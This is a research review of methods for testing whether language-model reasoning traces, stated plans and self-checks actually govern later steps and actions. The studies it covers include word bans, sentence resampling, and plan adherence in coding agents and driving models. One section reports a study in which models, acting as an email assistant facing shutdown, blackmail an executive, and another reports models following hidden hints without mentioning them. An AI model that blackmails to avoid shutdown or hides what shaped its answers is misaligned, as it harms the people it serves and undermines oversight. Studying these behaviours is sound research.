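A model under a word ban can still check its work in other words, and this is the biggest difficulty in interpreting these experiments. In one NoWait trace, QvQ-72B-Preview, a vision model reasoning in English about a video of a pendulum, replaced banned English words with translations that the list didn't cover. It wrote the Chinese words for "any" and "another", and "other factors" became "otros factors".

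The model also still makes whole checks under the ban. Wang and colleagues compare two Qwen3-32B traces on an AMC problem with two equations. In the ordinary trace, the model derives essentially the same algebra five times. Under the ban, it still rejects an impossible root and tests its answer in both equations, but does each once. They conclude that NoWait makes reflection more efficient without removing it, which seems a fair reading of that trace. If the model still reflects under the ban, the benchmark results can't show that reflection is unnecessary.

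The pendulum trace is different. The ordinary version considers conservation of energy and goes through the options before choosing D. Under the ban, the model describes the video, calls it well structured, and then answers D without discussing any of the options. Wang and colleagues present this as more direct reasoning. It looks more like an answer with no written reasoning behind it that happened to match the ordinary version's.

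In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) studied substitution directly, using the 1.5B and 7B R1 distillations. They banned a broader list of words, including "I", "we" and "let", and had GPT-5.4-mini judge whether each response still contained reflection. In the 7B model's answers to GSM8K, almost all the reflective responses remained reflective under the ban. One response under the ban reads "There must be a mistake in my understanding", goes back to the problem, and changes its answer from 170 to 350.

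They also ran a control that the NoWait comparison lacks. Banning common words may hurt a model even if the words have little to do with reflection, so they banned other words too. The table gives the 7B model's accuracy (%) on the first attempt.

| Words banned | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 38.7 | 21.6 | 91.2 |
| Reflection words | 66.0 | 41.5 | 23.4 | 89.5 |
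| Random words | 61.5 | 39.0 | 20.1 | 88.8 |
| Equally frequent words | 64.9 | 39.4 | 20.5 | 88.4 |

On GSM8K, banning reflection words lowered the score by 1.7 points, but banning a random list of other words lowered it at least as much. This suggests that the drop comes from disrupting the model's output, not specifically from removing reflection. Disruption may also explain some of the losses in distilled models under NoWait. The control is imperfect, though, because the random list includes "total", "value" and "result", which a model may need for solving word problems.

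The length limit of only 4,096 tokens probably explains the gains in the table. The 7B model scored 21.6% on AIME 2024 under this limit and 50.8% in tests by Liu, Shen and colleagues, who allowed eight times as many tokens. Most of its traces on hard problems presumably hit the limit before finishing, so anything that shortened them could help.

Yu and colleagues also tried asking the model to avoid the words instead of blocking them. The instruction suppressed the words poorly and could even make "wait" more common. On GSM8K, however, it turned most of the 7B model's reflective responses into unreflective ones, and accuracy fell by 3.5 points, twice as much as under the token ban. The instruction itself may have caused this drop, rather than the loss of reflection, because an instruction to avoid random words lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

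Their evidence that reflection persisted rests on a language model's judgement, which can mislead. Kou and colleagues had ten experts agree on labels for 60 sentences, taken from a model before and after reinforcement learning. The share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9% by the experts' labels, but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% by those of one of the two judge models. The other judge agreed closely with the experts, so not all judge models have this problem, but a human check is still worthwhile.

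### Separating the explanations

If accuracy doesn't change after a ban, the checks may have had no effect, the model may have checked using different words, or there may have been few errors to correct. The last possibility is the easiest to test, by counting how many first answers were wrong. Qwen3-32B scored 97.5% on AMC 2023 without a ban, so its small loss there may provide almost no evidence about checking. The distilled models lost more accuracy on AIME 2025 than on AMC, so testing only on the easier set would be misleading.

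To separate the first two, experimenters could combine the ban with planted errors and compare how often the model still reaches the right answer.

| What the checks do | Recovery without the ban | Recovery with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | low | low |
| Catch errors, in whatever words are available | high | high |
| Catch errors, but only when the banned words open them | high | low |

If errors are rare, accuracy on ordinary problems might barely change in any of these cases. Someone still needs to read the continuations, since a model may recover by silently working from the question without checking anything. The test also needs the control with other banned words, and a length limit high enough that shorter traces gain no advantage. Banning words only after the first candidate answer would make the test more precise, because a ban throughout the trace averages over two quite different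 uses of "wait". *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" that comes before the jump in the answer's probability, which usually extends or reconsiders the reasoning, from one that comes after it, which usually double-checks.

Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which Kou and colleagues tested, never learned the habit of writing "wait". It used the word four times in 2.4 million tokens, with no rise in "hmm" or "let me check", and it gets 91.4% on MATH-500. High accuracy on such problems therefore doesn't require this vocabulary. Counting words can't show whether the model checks its work in plainer language or makes fewer mistakes to begin with.

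The 2026 studies by Long, Yu and their colleagues tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters, all released in 2025, mostly on mathematics, so it's unclear how far any of this applies to stronger systems. Harder problems leave more errors to catch, which should make a ban on words like "wait" more harmful, but a more capable model may also be better at finding substitutes for them.

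## Testing whether an early plan governs later steps

One way to test whether an early plan governs later steps is to replace it with something else the model might have written, let the model continue to the end, and repeat this often enough to see how the answers shift. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) ran this test sentence by sentence on 20 traces in *Thought Anchors*. Banning words reveals little about plans, because a plan such as "I'll factor 360, then add one to each exponent" uses ordinary vocabulary. Forced answering also reveals little, because it gives the model no chance to carry out the plan.

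### Resampling one sentence

To test a sentence S, Bogdan and colleagues have the model continue 100 times from just before S and 100 times from just after it. In the continuations from before S, the model writes a new sentence in place of S, but this is often only a paraphrase, which reveals little about what would happen without S. The researchers therefore compare the two sentences with an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. They keep a continuation only if its new sentence is less similar to S than the median.

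This leaves two sets of final answers, one with S in place and one with a different sentence there. Counterfactual importance is the KL divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

importance(S) = Σ P(a) · ln[P(a) / Q(a)]

The sum runs over every final answer a. P(a) is the share of continuations that end in a when a different sentence replaces S, and Q(a) is the share when S stays.

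Here are some made-up figures for the plan in the divisor trace.

| First sentence | Answers of 24 | Answers of 12 | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original plan | 90% | 10% | |
| Any resampled sentence, paraphrases included | 75% | 25% | 0.09 |
| Only sentences with a different meaning | 60% | 40% | 0.31 |

The last value is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. Leaving the paraphrases in would hide most of the plan's effect. The measure is never negative, so a plan that makes a solution worse can score as highly as one that makes it better.

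For comparison, Bogdan and colleagues also calculate forced-answer importance. They force the model to answer 100 times before S and 100 times after it, then take the KL divergence between the two sets of answers.

### Plans, doubts and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues mainly studied the 14-billion-parameter Qwen distillation of DeepSeek-R1. They picked ten MATH problems that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. They used GPT-4o to label each sentence by its role, and excluded from the analysis any sentences written after the model had converged on an answer.

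Calculations had the highest forced-answer importance, but plans and expressions of uncertainty (which include backtracking) had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts. A natural explanation is that a calculation changes what the model can answer at that point, but an earlier plan had already made the calculation very likely. The 8-billion-parameter Llama distillation showed a similar pattern on the same ten problems.

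Sentences that verify earlier work had lower counterfactual importance, which is consistent with many checks only confirming an answer. This result doesn't cover every sentence containing "wait", because a sentence such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier" is classified as uncertainty rather than verification.

Ten problems is a small sample, and the researchers chose them because the outcome could go either way. The low rank of calculations isn't settled either. Du and colleagues found, using their self-advantage measure, that calculations were among the steps most likely to be consequential in Qwen3-1.7B's thinking mode. They used a much smaller model and didn't filter out paraphrases, so the two results may be compatible.

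One trace gives an example of a high-scoring sentence. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first planned to count the digits and multiply by four, which gives 20. The chance of a correct final answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply when sentence 13 proposed converting the number to decimal. The conversion gives 419,430, which needs only 19 binary digits because the leading 6 is written as 110 rather than 0110. Forced answering did not detect this change because the model had not yet done the conversion.

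In this trace the model carried out the new plan, expanding the powers of 16, adding them up and working out the number of bits. But this plan, which mattered most, had replaced the opening one. GPT-4o's "plan" label also covers much smaller things, including "So, let's compute" before a logarithm and a guess that leading zeros don't count. So a high average for this category is weaker evidence about opening plans than it first appears.

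### What the attention evidence adds

Bogdan and colleagues also looked for what they call receiver heads, attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. In the 14B model, the 16 most concentrated heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and very little to calculations.

This agrees with the resampling result for plans and doubts but not for self-checks, which get a lot of attention but have little effect on the answer. The rank correlation between a sentence's receiver-head score and its resampling effect on later sentences averaged 0.22 and was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, so the link is consistent but weak.

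The researchers switched off 512 of the model's 1,920 attention heads. Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 27.7% when they chose receiver heads, and to 37.3% when they chose mostly other heads from the same layers. When they switched off 256 heads, the difference between the two choices was only about four points. Receiver heads seem to matter more than most, but the result doesn't show that they matter because they attend to plans.

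Attention weights don't establish causes, so the researchers ran a third test. They blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the token probabilities in each later sentence changed. These effects also correlated only weakly with the resampling effects, averaging 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers used this method mainly to trace links within the base-16 example, where it connected the doubt in sentence 12 to the point, 31 sentences later, where the model identified the conflict between 19 and 20. This single example doesn't test whether plans generally affect steps further ahead than calculations do.

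### Early sentences have more text after them

Plans might have high counterfactual importance only because they tend to come early. An early sentence has more text after it that can change, and the model is usually further from settling on an answer. Any early sentence might therefore score highly, whatever it contains.

In *Thought Anchors*, sentences that restate the problem come about a tenth of the way through on average and have moderate to high importance. Self-checks mostly come in the second half and score lower. Statements of the final answer come last and score lowest. Bogdan and colleagues plot each category's importance against its average position, but they don't compare plans and calculations at matched positions, so we don't know how much of the difference in importance would remain if position were held constant.

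Some evidence points away from position. In the base-16 trace, GPT-4o labelled eight sentences as plans, and they run from sentence 3 to sentence 72, so plans aren't confined to the opening. The existing data should allow a matched comparison that pairs each plan with a calculation from the same part of the same trace, at a point where the model had a similar chance of success.

Early text can matter without being a plan. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took correct solutions to AIME problems, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and placed the rest at the start of the model's reasoning. In an altered version, they also changed the right answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. The model then continued from the word "Alternatively".

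| Model | Right answers after a correct first step (%) | Right answers after an altered first step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4 | 37.0 |

When Liao and colleagues put a wrong number at the start of the trace, the models did much worse, even though the plan was unchanged. They didn't insert the same text later in the trace, so the experiment can't show that the early position was responsible. The number they altered was also the answer itself, so the models may simply have copied it.

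*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) describes a method in which a reasoning model takes over from a base model for a small number of tokens. Planning tokens made up only 1.9% of the base model's classifiable tokens but 33.3% of those the reasoning model took over. This fits the idea that a few choices steer a long stretch of routine work. The same result could also arise if takeovers tend to come early, so it doesn't rule out position as the explanation.

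### Plans that come back after removal

Suppose we delete "I'll factor 360, then add one to each exponent", and the model begins "360 = 2³ · 3² · 5, so the exponents are 3, 2 and 1". The model is still following the deleted plan. As with self-advantage, the deleted sentence would score close to zero, although its content still shapes everything that follows.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) developed a measure for this situation. After removing a sentence, they search the new continuation for its closest match. If the match is similar enough, they resample from that point, and they repeat this until the content no longer reappears. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They then recalculate the sentence's importance using only continuations in which its content never reappears.

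They applied this to four open reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the model, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. For each model, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds and had almost no effect on the decision (a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Critical planning statements were harder to remove, and removing them had larger effects.

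In this scenario, the ordinary counterfactual measure gave all types of sentence fairly similar scores. Plans ranked high, as they had in mathematics, only under the stricter measure, which counts a continuation only if nothing like the removed sentence appears in it again. If the removed sentence is a plan to threaten the executive by email, the continuations that count never mention such a threat, so they rarely end in blackmail. Removing a remark about survival still leaves the model free to plan the threat. Some of the difference between plans and other sentences therefore comes from how the measure selects continuations.

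Resilience is more useful for judging whether a written plan causes the later steps. If a plan keeps coming back, the sentence probably reported a plan the model had already formed, or one that the question and the earlier text made almost inevitable. The written plan would then be more a sign of where the trace was going than the cause.

Activations give little sign of a detailed plan for the whole solution. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer from each point in a trace, using Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the same 12 tasks. In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The smaller model's probe stayed near 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, until the model had counted the last digit, and then passed 90%. On easier tasks, probes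 found a rough early signal of the answer. Xu and colleagues conclude that models mostly prepare the next step rather than working out the whole path in advance.

But a model could have a plan to count the digits one by one before it has computed whether the total is even. Showing such a hidden plan would require finding a representation of the *method* and changing the model's behavior by altering that representation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) requires this kind of causal evidence, but for much simpler tasks, such as ending a sentence with "an accountant". Only Qwen3 models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently on these tasks.

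There is also good evidence that the written text itself has an effect. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the opening sentences of each trace to a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Since the hint was gone, the text must have carried its influence. The effect usually built up over many sentences rather than coming from a single one.

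### Influence and adherence

All of these measures test whether a plan changes the final answer. I'll use "adherence" for a separate property, whether the model does what the plan says. The divisor trace shows how one can occur without the other. In each row below, an experimenter changes one line, deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue.

| Changed line | What the model does if it follows the line | Final answer if it does | Final answer if it returns to a correct factorisation |
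|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll list the divisors in pairs" | writes 1 × 360, 2 × 180 and ten more pairs | 24 | 24 |
| "I'll factor 360, then multiply the exponents" | multiplies 3 · 2 · 1 | 6 | 24 |
| "360 = 2³ · 3³ · 5" | multiplies 4 · 4 · 2 | 32 | 24 |

In the first row, the new plan is valid, so the answer should be 24 whether or not the model follows it. The KL divergence would be zero even if every later line had changed, so only the steps can show whether the model followed the plan. The second row uses a wrong plan, so following it would change the answer, but a model that gets 24 may have either noticed the mistake or ignored the plan. The third row uses the earlier planted error, which replaces a calculation. An answer of 32 there is not evidence about the plan's effect, because the method is still to add one to each exponent and multiply.

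A plan can also influence the answer even when the model doesn't follow it. After writing "I'll list the divisors in pairs", the model might write three pairs, lose track, and guess 20. Or a plan that mentions prime factors might lead the model to apply the usual formula in a way the plan didn't describe. In both cases the plan sets the topic and changes the chance of reaching 24.

Bogdan and colleagues come closer to measuring adherence to a plan by testing how one sentence affects another. They compare how often a later sentence, or a close match to it, appears when the earlier sentence is present and when a different sentence replaces it. In one problem, the model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of a later sentence, "Starting with the 4's", by 39 percentage points.

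In the same trace, the model announced a check after counting 187 fours and 98 eights, a difference of 89. It wrote that it would check the hundreds place for 4s again, "just to be thorough". This sentence changed what the model wrote next, raising the chance of the follow-up, which begins "Correct", by 43 percentage points and the chance of the closing statement of the answer by 41. But the check missed the error. The right answer is 90, because the units place has 49 fours and the model had counted 48. It rechecked the hundreds place, where its count of 89 fours was right.

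### Training a model to follow its plan

If adherence is partly a habit, training should be able to change it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore-Execute Chain*, trained Qwen3 models, with thinking mode off, to write a short numbered plan and then a solution that follows it. They compared two ways of making the training examples:

- In the reverse order, a model solves the problem, then summarises its solution as a plan. The training example puts the plan in front of the original solution.
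- In the causal order, a model solves the problem and summarises the solution as before, but then writes a *new* solution from the plan. The training example uses the new solution.

A judge model scored each trained model's solutions 1 for following the plan strictly, 0.5 for following it partly and 0 for not following it. The average was 0.499 with the reverse order and 0.998 with the causal order. Yang, Zhang and colleagues explain that the reverse order teaches the model to ignore the plan, because the solution was written without the plan in view.

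That explanation may be incomplete. In the reverse order, the plan is a summary of the solution and still matches it, so the model has some reason to use the plan there too. The causal order also included an explicit instruction to follow the plan exactly and number each step to match. Solutions written this way tend to repeat the plan's headings, which would make adherence easier to learn and to judge.

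Repeating the headings isn't the same as carrying out the steps. During reinforcement learning, the researchers added a small reward term for matching step titles:

r = 0.1 · (number of shared titles / number of titles in the longer list − 1)

A plan with four titles and a solution with five, three of them shared, would get 0.1 · (3/5 − 1) = −0.04. The term doesn't measure the work under the titles. In one of the paper's examples, about a table tennis tournament, step 5 of the plan is to solve an equation for the number of players. Under the same heading, the solution has "Try L=3", a guess that happens to work. This is closer to a different plan, printed elsewhere in the paper, which proposes testing small values.

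They also report a "plan-free" score for solutions that answer without the plan, which was 0.864 with the reverse order and 1.000 with the causal order. They say little about how they obtained it. If the judge compared plans with solutions the model wrote without seeing them, a perfect score would mean that a solution can match a plan without depending on it.

Better adherence came with only modest gains in accuracy. After the full training, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 61.5% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 60.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Letting the model choose among several of its own plans before solving did not clearly improve accuracy. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it got 11 right with one greedy solution per problem, and 13, 8, 12 and 12 right when choosing from 4, 8, 16 and 32 plans. The model may be a poor judge of plans, or its plans may be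 too similar for the choice to matter.

Strict adherence also has a drawback. Yang, Zhang and colleagues note that the model carries out a flawed plan in full instead of correcting it. A model trained this way would be more likely to answer 6 after the wrong plan in the divisor table. Its plan would govern its steps more, but the model would be worse at noticing that the plan had failed.

### What happens when someone swaps the plan

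A high adherence score needs a comparison, since a vague plan would fit almost any solution. *AURAL* (2026), a paper on speech models that write a plan before replying, provides one. An automatic judge found that 91.3% of 300 replies fully carried out their stated plan, but only 6.0% did when the researchers paired each plan with a reply from a randomly chosen example. So the plans were specific, and the judge was selective. But a random reply usually belongs to a different conversation, and the conversation alone might lead to the same reply with or without a plan. A tougher control would use a reply to the same speaker that the model wrote without a plan.

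Replacing the plan avoids this problem. Some of the clearest recent examples come from robotics, where models take camera images and an instruction, write out reasoning, and output movements. The two available results support different conclusions.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) left the instruction intact but changed the object named in the reasoning, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". This did the most damage of the seven ways of corrupting the reasoning that were tested. The policy evidently used the target named in its reasoning, even though the instruction still named the correct one.

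*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) found that a policy called DeepThinkVLA depended much less on its stated reasoning. When the stated choices of action were reversed, the robot's success rate went from 86% to 91%, a difference that could be chance. If the robot had been following those choices, it should have failed more often. Success was 89% with corrected reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. The gripper commands did differ from the original run in 18.6% to 26.7% of edited traces, so the edits had some effect on behaviour. If the policy can do the task from the image and the instruction, a reversed plan may alter individual movements without affecting the outcome. Reinforcement learning meant to tie this policy's actions to its reasoning evidently hadn't made the link reliable.

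Neither experiment measures how often a reasoning model would list pairs of divisors after someone replaced its plan to factor 360. To measure this, one would count how often the model's next steps follow each of two valid plans, and how often it uses each method when given no plan. *The Default Trap* (2026) does something similar for agents with tools, comparing two permissible priorities against the same no-plan baseline. Without that baseline, a model that factors 360 in 95% of its traces anyway would appear to follow a plan to factor it.

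The source of the replacement also matters. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, alternatives and similar thoughts into traces, and had a judge decide whether the model then changed direction. They wrote some of the sentences themselves and got others by resampling the same model at the same point.

| Task | Handwritten: changed direction (%) | Handwritten: no effect (%) | Resampled: changed direction (%) | Resampled: no effect (%) |
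|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail scenario | 64.7 | 24.5 | 67.4 | 11.4 |
| Whistleblowing scenario | 78.5 | 14.0 | 87.4 | 7.1 |
| MATH problems | 64.7 | 9.2 | 55.1 | 32.3 |

In the two decision scenarios, the models ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as resampled ones, and handwritten sentences changed the final decision much less. A model might therefore disregard a handwritten plan that it would have followed if the plan were its own. On MATH problems, handwritten sentences caused more immediate changes of direction than resampled ones, so a handwritten plan could make a model seem more likely to follow plans than it is. An experiment on the divisor problem would benefit from using both kinds of plan, with "I'll list the divisors in pairs" sampled from the model itself where possible.

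## Whether agents carry out the plans they declare

Agents are easier to check against their stated plans than models that work only in text. A model working in text can write a heading such as "solve the equation" and then guess a value, as happened in one solution in the last section, and only a close reader would notice because the plan and the work are both text. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or the controls of a car, and its log records each action separately from what the model writes about it. If an agent writes that it will run the tests, a reader can check the log for a test command.

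### Scoring adherence

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, score adherence separately from the quality of the plan, since an agent can strictly follow a plan that doesn't do what the user asked. They also leave the score out for agents that show no explicit plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, work roughly as follows:

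1. Extract the plan the agent wrote before acting.
2. Split it into units that an action could carry out, and drop explanations.
3. Match the units to actions in the log, in order, allowing extra actions in between.
4. If the agent explicitly replans, judge its later actions against the revised plan.
5. Report how many units it completed and whether it kept their order, whatever the outcome of the task.

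One of the paper's examples comes from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The plan is to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent visits one countertop, finds the mug on a second, and does the rest in order. All six planned steps match the agent's actions, and the extra visit does not count against the agent.

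The fourth step is necessary, but an agent that keeps rewriting its plan to match what it has just done would score perfectly. A scorer should therefore also record how much the plan changed and whether each change came before the actions it covers.

The third step is hard to do reliably. Two people judged whether 100 ALFWorld runs had kept to their plans and agreed on only 71% of them (a kappa of 0.35). Oota and colleagues' rule-based program agreed with each person about as well as the two agreed with each other, so the adherence rates it produces are approximate.

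### Plans written by someone else

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, software that lets a language model search, edit and run code. The tasks were real bug reports, mostly from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The agent's standing instructions contained a four-phase plan: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The study therefore measures how well models follow a plan they didn't write.

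Four models worked under eight settings: the standard plan, no plan, two plans with a phase missing, two with phases added, one with the order changed, and the standard plan repeated every five steps. Rules assigned each action to a phase, and these labels matched those of two human annotators almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.99 on 320 actions). Identifying what an action does is evidently much easier than judging whether a whole run kept to a loosely worded plan.

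The compliance score combines three parts:

coverage = planned phases that occur / planned phases

order = longest set of phases that first occur in the planned order / planned phases

fidelity = planned phases / (planned phases + other kinds of phase that occur)

compliance = (coverage · order · fidelity)^(1/3)

An agent that reproduces the bug before navigating, but otherwise follows the plan exactly, scores 1, 3/4 and 1, for a compliance of 0.91. An agent that only navigates and patches scores 1/2, 1/2 and 1, for a compliance of 0.63.

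Under the standard plan, Devstral-small, a 24-billion-parameter coding model, went through the phases in order but added many actions of its own. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but often skipped or reordered phases. DeepSeek-R1 complied least. The table gives average compliance in the setting with reminders.

| Model | Bugs it fixed | Bugs it didn't fix |
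|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Devstral's high score doesn't show that the plan guided it. With no plan, most of its runs still followed the standard order. When the plan told it to patch before reproducing the bug, its order score on the bugs it fixed was 0.75, exactly what the formula gives an agent that ignores the change and keeps to the old order. Devstral seems to have learned this workflow in training, and the standard plan happened to describe it.

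*The Default Trap* guards against this by using paired plans and a no-plan baseline. In one hotel task, changing one word makes the plan put prices first instead of ratings, and the study then measures which information the agent looks up.

The plan in SWE-agent affected success, though not always by getting models to follow it. Removing the plan lowered the success of all four models, and the DeepSeek models lost the most even though they had followed it least. Reminders raised success in every model but clearly raised compliance only in DeepSeek-V3. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues suggest that reminders keep the agent from drifting into irrelevant work, which could help even if it doesn't go through more of the plan's phases.

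They also conclude that a poor plan hurts more than no plan. Success fell when the plan left out reproducing the bug, and GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan left out validation. Agents may treat a missing phase as an instruction to skip it, since Devstral and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently with a plan that omitted reproduction than with no plan.

The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 is weaker. R1 wrote malformed tool calls on 349 problems when the plan left out the reproduction phase, but on 413 when the plan only added a harmless summary of the changes at the end, so these failures probably had little to do with the quality of the plan.

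Compliance also fell by an average of 13% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that models are less likely to have seen in training. That comparison used only 31 problems.

### Plans the agent writes itself

Oota and colleagues had three open models write their own plans. Each model first chose one of four patterns:

- A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps that the agent doesn't revise.
- A sequential plan proceeds one step at a time, and the agent may revise the rest after each result.
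- A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals and those into smaller steps.
- A search plan sets out several competing approaches.

The agent then chose one action at a time, seeing each result before choosing the next, and nothing held it to the plan. It counted as having followed its plan only if every scorable step matched in order. Depending on the model, this happened in 22% to 27% of runs on ALFWorld, 12% to 25% on SWE-bench Verified, and, on two benchmarks of web tasks, 28% to 45% on Mind2Web and 42% to 68% on WebArena.

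The table shows the share of Mind2Web runs that kept their plan, with the average number of planned steps in brackets.

| Model | Sequential | Predefined | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.6% (4.1) | 29.0% (4.7) | 14.5% (9.8) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 51.0% (3.6) | 25.8% (4.1) | 17.3% (6.6) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 69.8% (2.8) | 15.1% (4.0) | 22.6% (6.1) |

Hierarchical plans did badly partly because they were long. An all-or-nothing score falls with length even if the agent is equally reliable at every step. An agent that carries out each step with a probability of 0.8 will complete a plan of 4.5 steps 37% of the time and a plan of 6.5 steps 23% of the time. DeepSeek's results on ALFWorld were close to this, at 36.7% for plans of four or five steps and 21.4% for six or seven. Gemma's rate fell from 49.6% to 4.8%, much too steeply for length alone to explain.

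In a second set of runs, a separate program for each pattern gave the agent its steps, so the software set the order. The remaining question is how much of the plan the agent completed within its limit of 24 actions. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Pattern | ALFWorld, steps completed (%) | ALFWorld, tasks solved (%) | SWE-bench, steps completed (%) | SWE-bench, tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
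| Predefined | 87.1 | 55.6 | 29.7 | 37.2 |
| Sequential | 100.0 | 63.3 | 100.0 | 39.5 |
| Hierarchical | 81.2 | 84.0 | 16.3 | 44.2 |
| Search | 99.6 | 91.8 | 92.7 | 40.0 |

Adherence had little relation to success in these results. On SWE-bench, hierarchical plans had the lowest completion rate and the highest success rate. But the completion rates aren't really comparable, because hierarchical plans on SWE-bench averaged nearly 14 steps, while sequential plans had fewer than four. The perfect sequential scores may also come from the replanning loophole, since the number of steps planned equals the number completed. For search, the completion rate covers whole candidate plans rather than ordered steps.

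DeepSeek solved 48.0% of ALFWorld tasks with its plan in the ordinary loop and 91.8% under the search program. Oota and colleagues attribute such gains to carrying out the plan with a matching program. But the programs also change how often the agent calls the model and how many attempts it gets. The search program executes about three rival plans and picks the best result. Three ordinary runs with the same judge solved 52.6%, so extra attempts explain only part of the gain. A more direct test of adherence would stay in the ordinary loop and compare runs of the same task in which the agent followed its plan with runs in which it didn't.

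### A car that doesn't do what its model wrote

The link between stated plans and actions can be much weaker. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on KITScenes LongTail, a collection of unusual driving scenes such as road closures and accidents. Each model wrote how it would steer and change speed, then produced a path for the car. A small classifier identified the actions in the text, and rules identified those in the path. Depending on the model, all the stated actions matched the path in only 3% to 50% of scenes.

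The researchers then removed the reasoning from four models built for driving. They scored each path from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert.

| Model | Score with reasoning | Score without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 |

Three models did slightly better without reasoning, and OneVL did slightly worse. OneVL is a special case because it computes its path from internal reasoning tokens before it writes any text, so its written explanation can't affect the path. Wagner and colleagues removed the internal tokens.

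When the two Alpamayo models' reasoning was made increasingly random until it was nonsense, the match between text and path worsened much more than the driving score did.

These results show that driving quality depends little on the text, though individual paths may still have changed, as the robot's gripper commands did in the last section.

Deleted or nonsensical reasoning also gives the model no rival plan to follow, and a rival plan can change its actions far more. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tested this on 400 pairs of ALFWorld actions. A model trained with the paper's method chose the right action 86.5% of the time with its own reasoning, 80.75% with none, and 50.75% with a plausible argument for the wrong action inserted. Before this training, the model followed the inserted argument 81.75% of the time. In the simple grid worlds of *The belief-action gap in language model agents*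 (2026), agents also followed reasoning transplanted from a different decision when they were made to act immediately after it. The driving models might therefore respond more to a coherent case for another manoeuvre than they did to nonsense.

When a model's stated plan and its path disagreed, the plan often described better driving. Wagner and colleagues used simple equations of vehicle motion to convert the stated actions into paths, which raised the average score for eight of the ten models. Some of that gain may come from the equations, which produce smooth paths whatever the plan. The two Alpamayo models, which drove best in the study, scored higher with their own paths than with those computed from their stated plans, so following those plans more closely would have made their driving worse.

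### Plans in text, and plans that have failed

The driving results are a poor guide to how a model follows a plan to factor 360. A driving model can work out a path from its camera images without using what it wrote. A model solving a problem in text writes both the plan and the steps as part of the same text, and each step can draw only on the question and the text so far. That may tie the steps more closely to the plan. Coding agents are closer to this case because they write their tool calls as text too, but they also receive error messages and file contents between steps. This new information can weaken the plan's influence or give the agent a good reason to abandon it. Low adherence in agents therefore doesn't imply low adherence in textual traces.

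The methods are more likely to apply to other tasks than the measured rates are. Reordering a plan, for example, would work just as well on mathematics problems. Matching the plan to what the model did would be harder there, because no log separates doing a step from claiming to have done it. Even an agent's log can show only that the agent ran a test, not that the result influenced the next patch.

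High adherence to a plan isn't evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal either. A script that runs the same four commands every time follows its plan perfectly, even when the second command fails. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues found a few bugs, between 4 and 16 per model, that the agent fixed reliably only when it had no plan. They inspected these runs and found that, with a plan, the agent wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug, then repeatedly patched and retested without success. That run would still get a higher compliance score than the run without a plan, in which the agent skipped the test and fixed the bug, though it may have remembered the fix from its training data.

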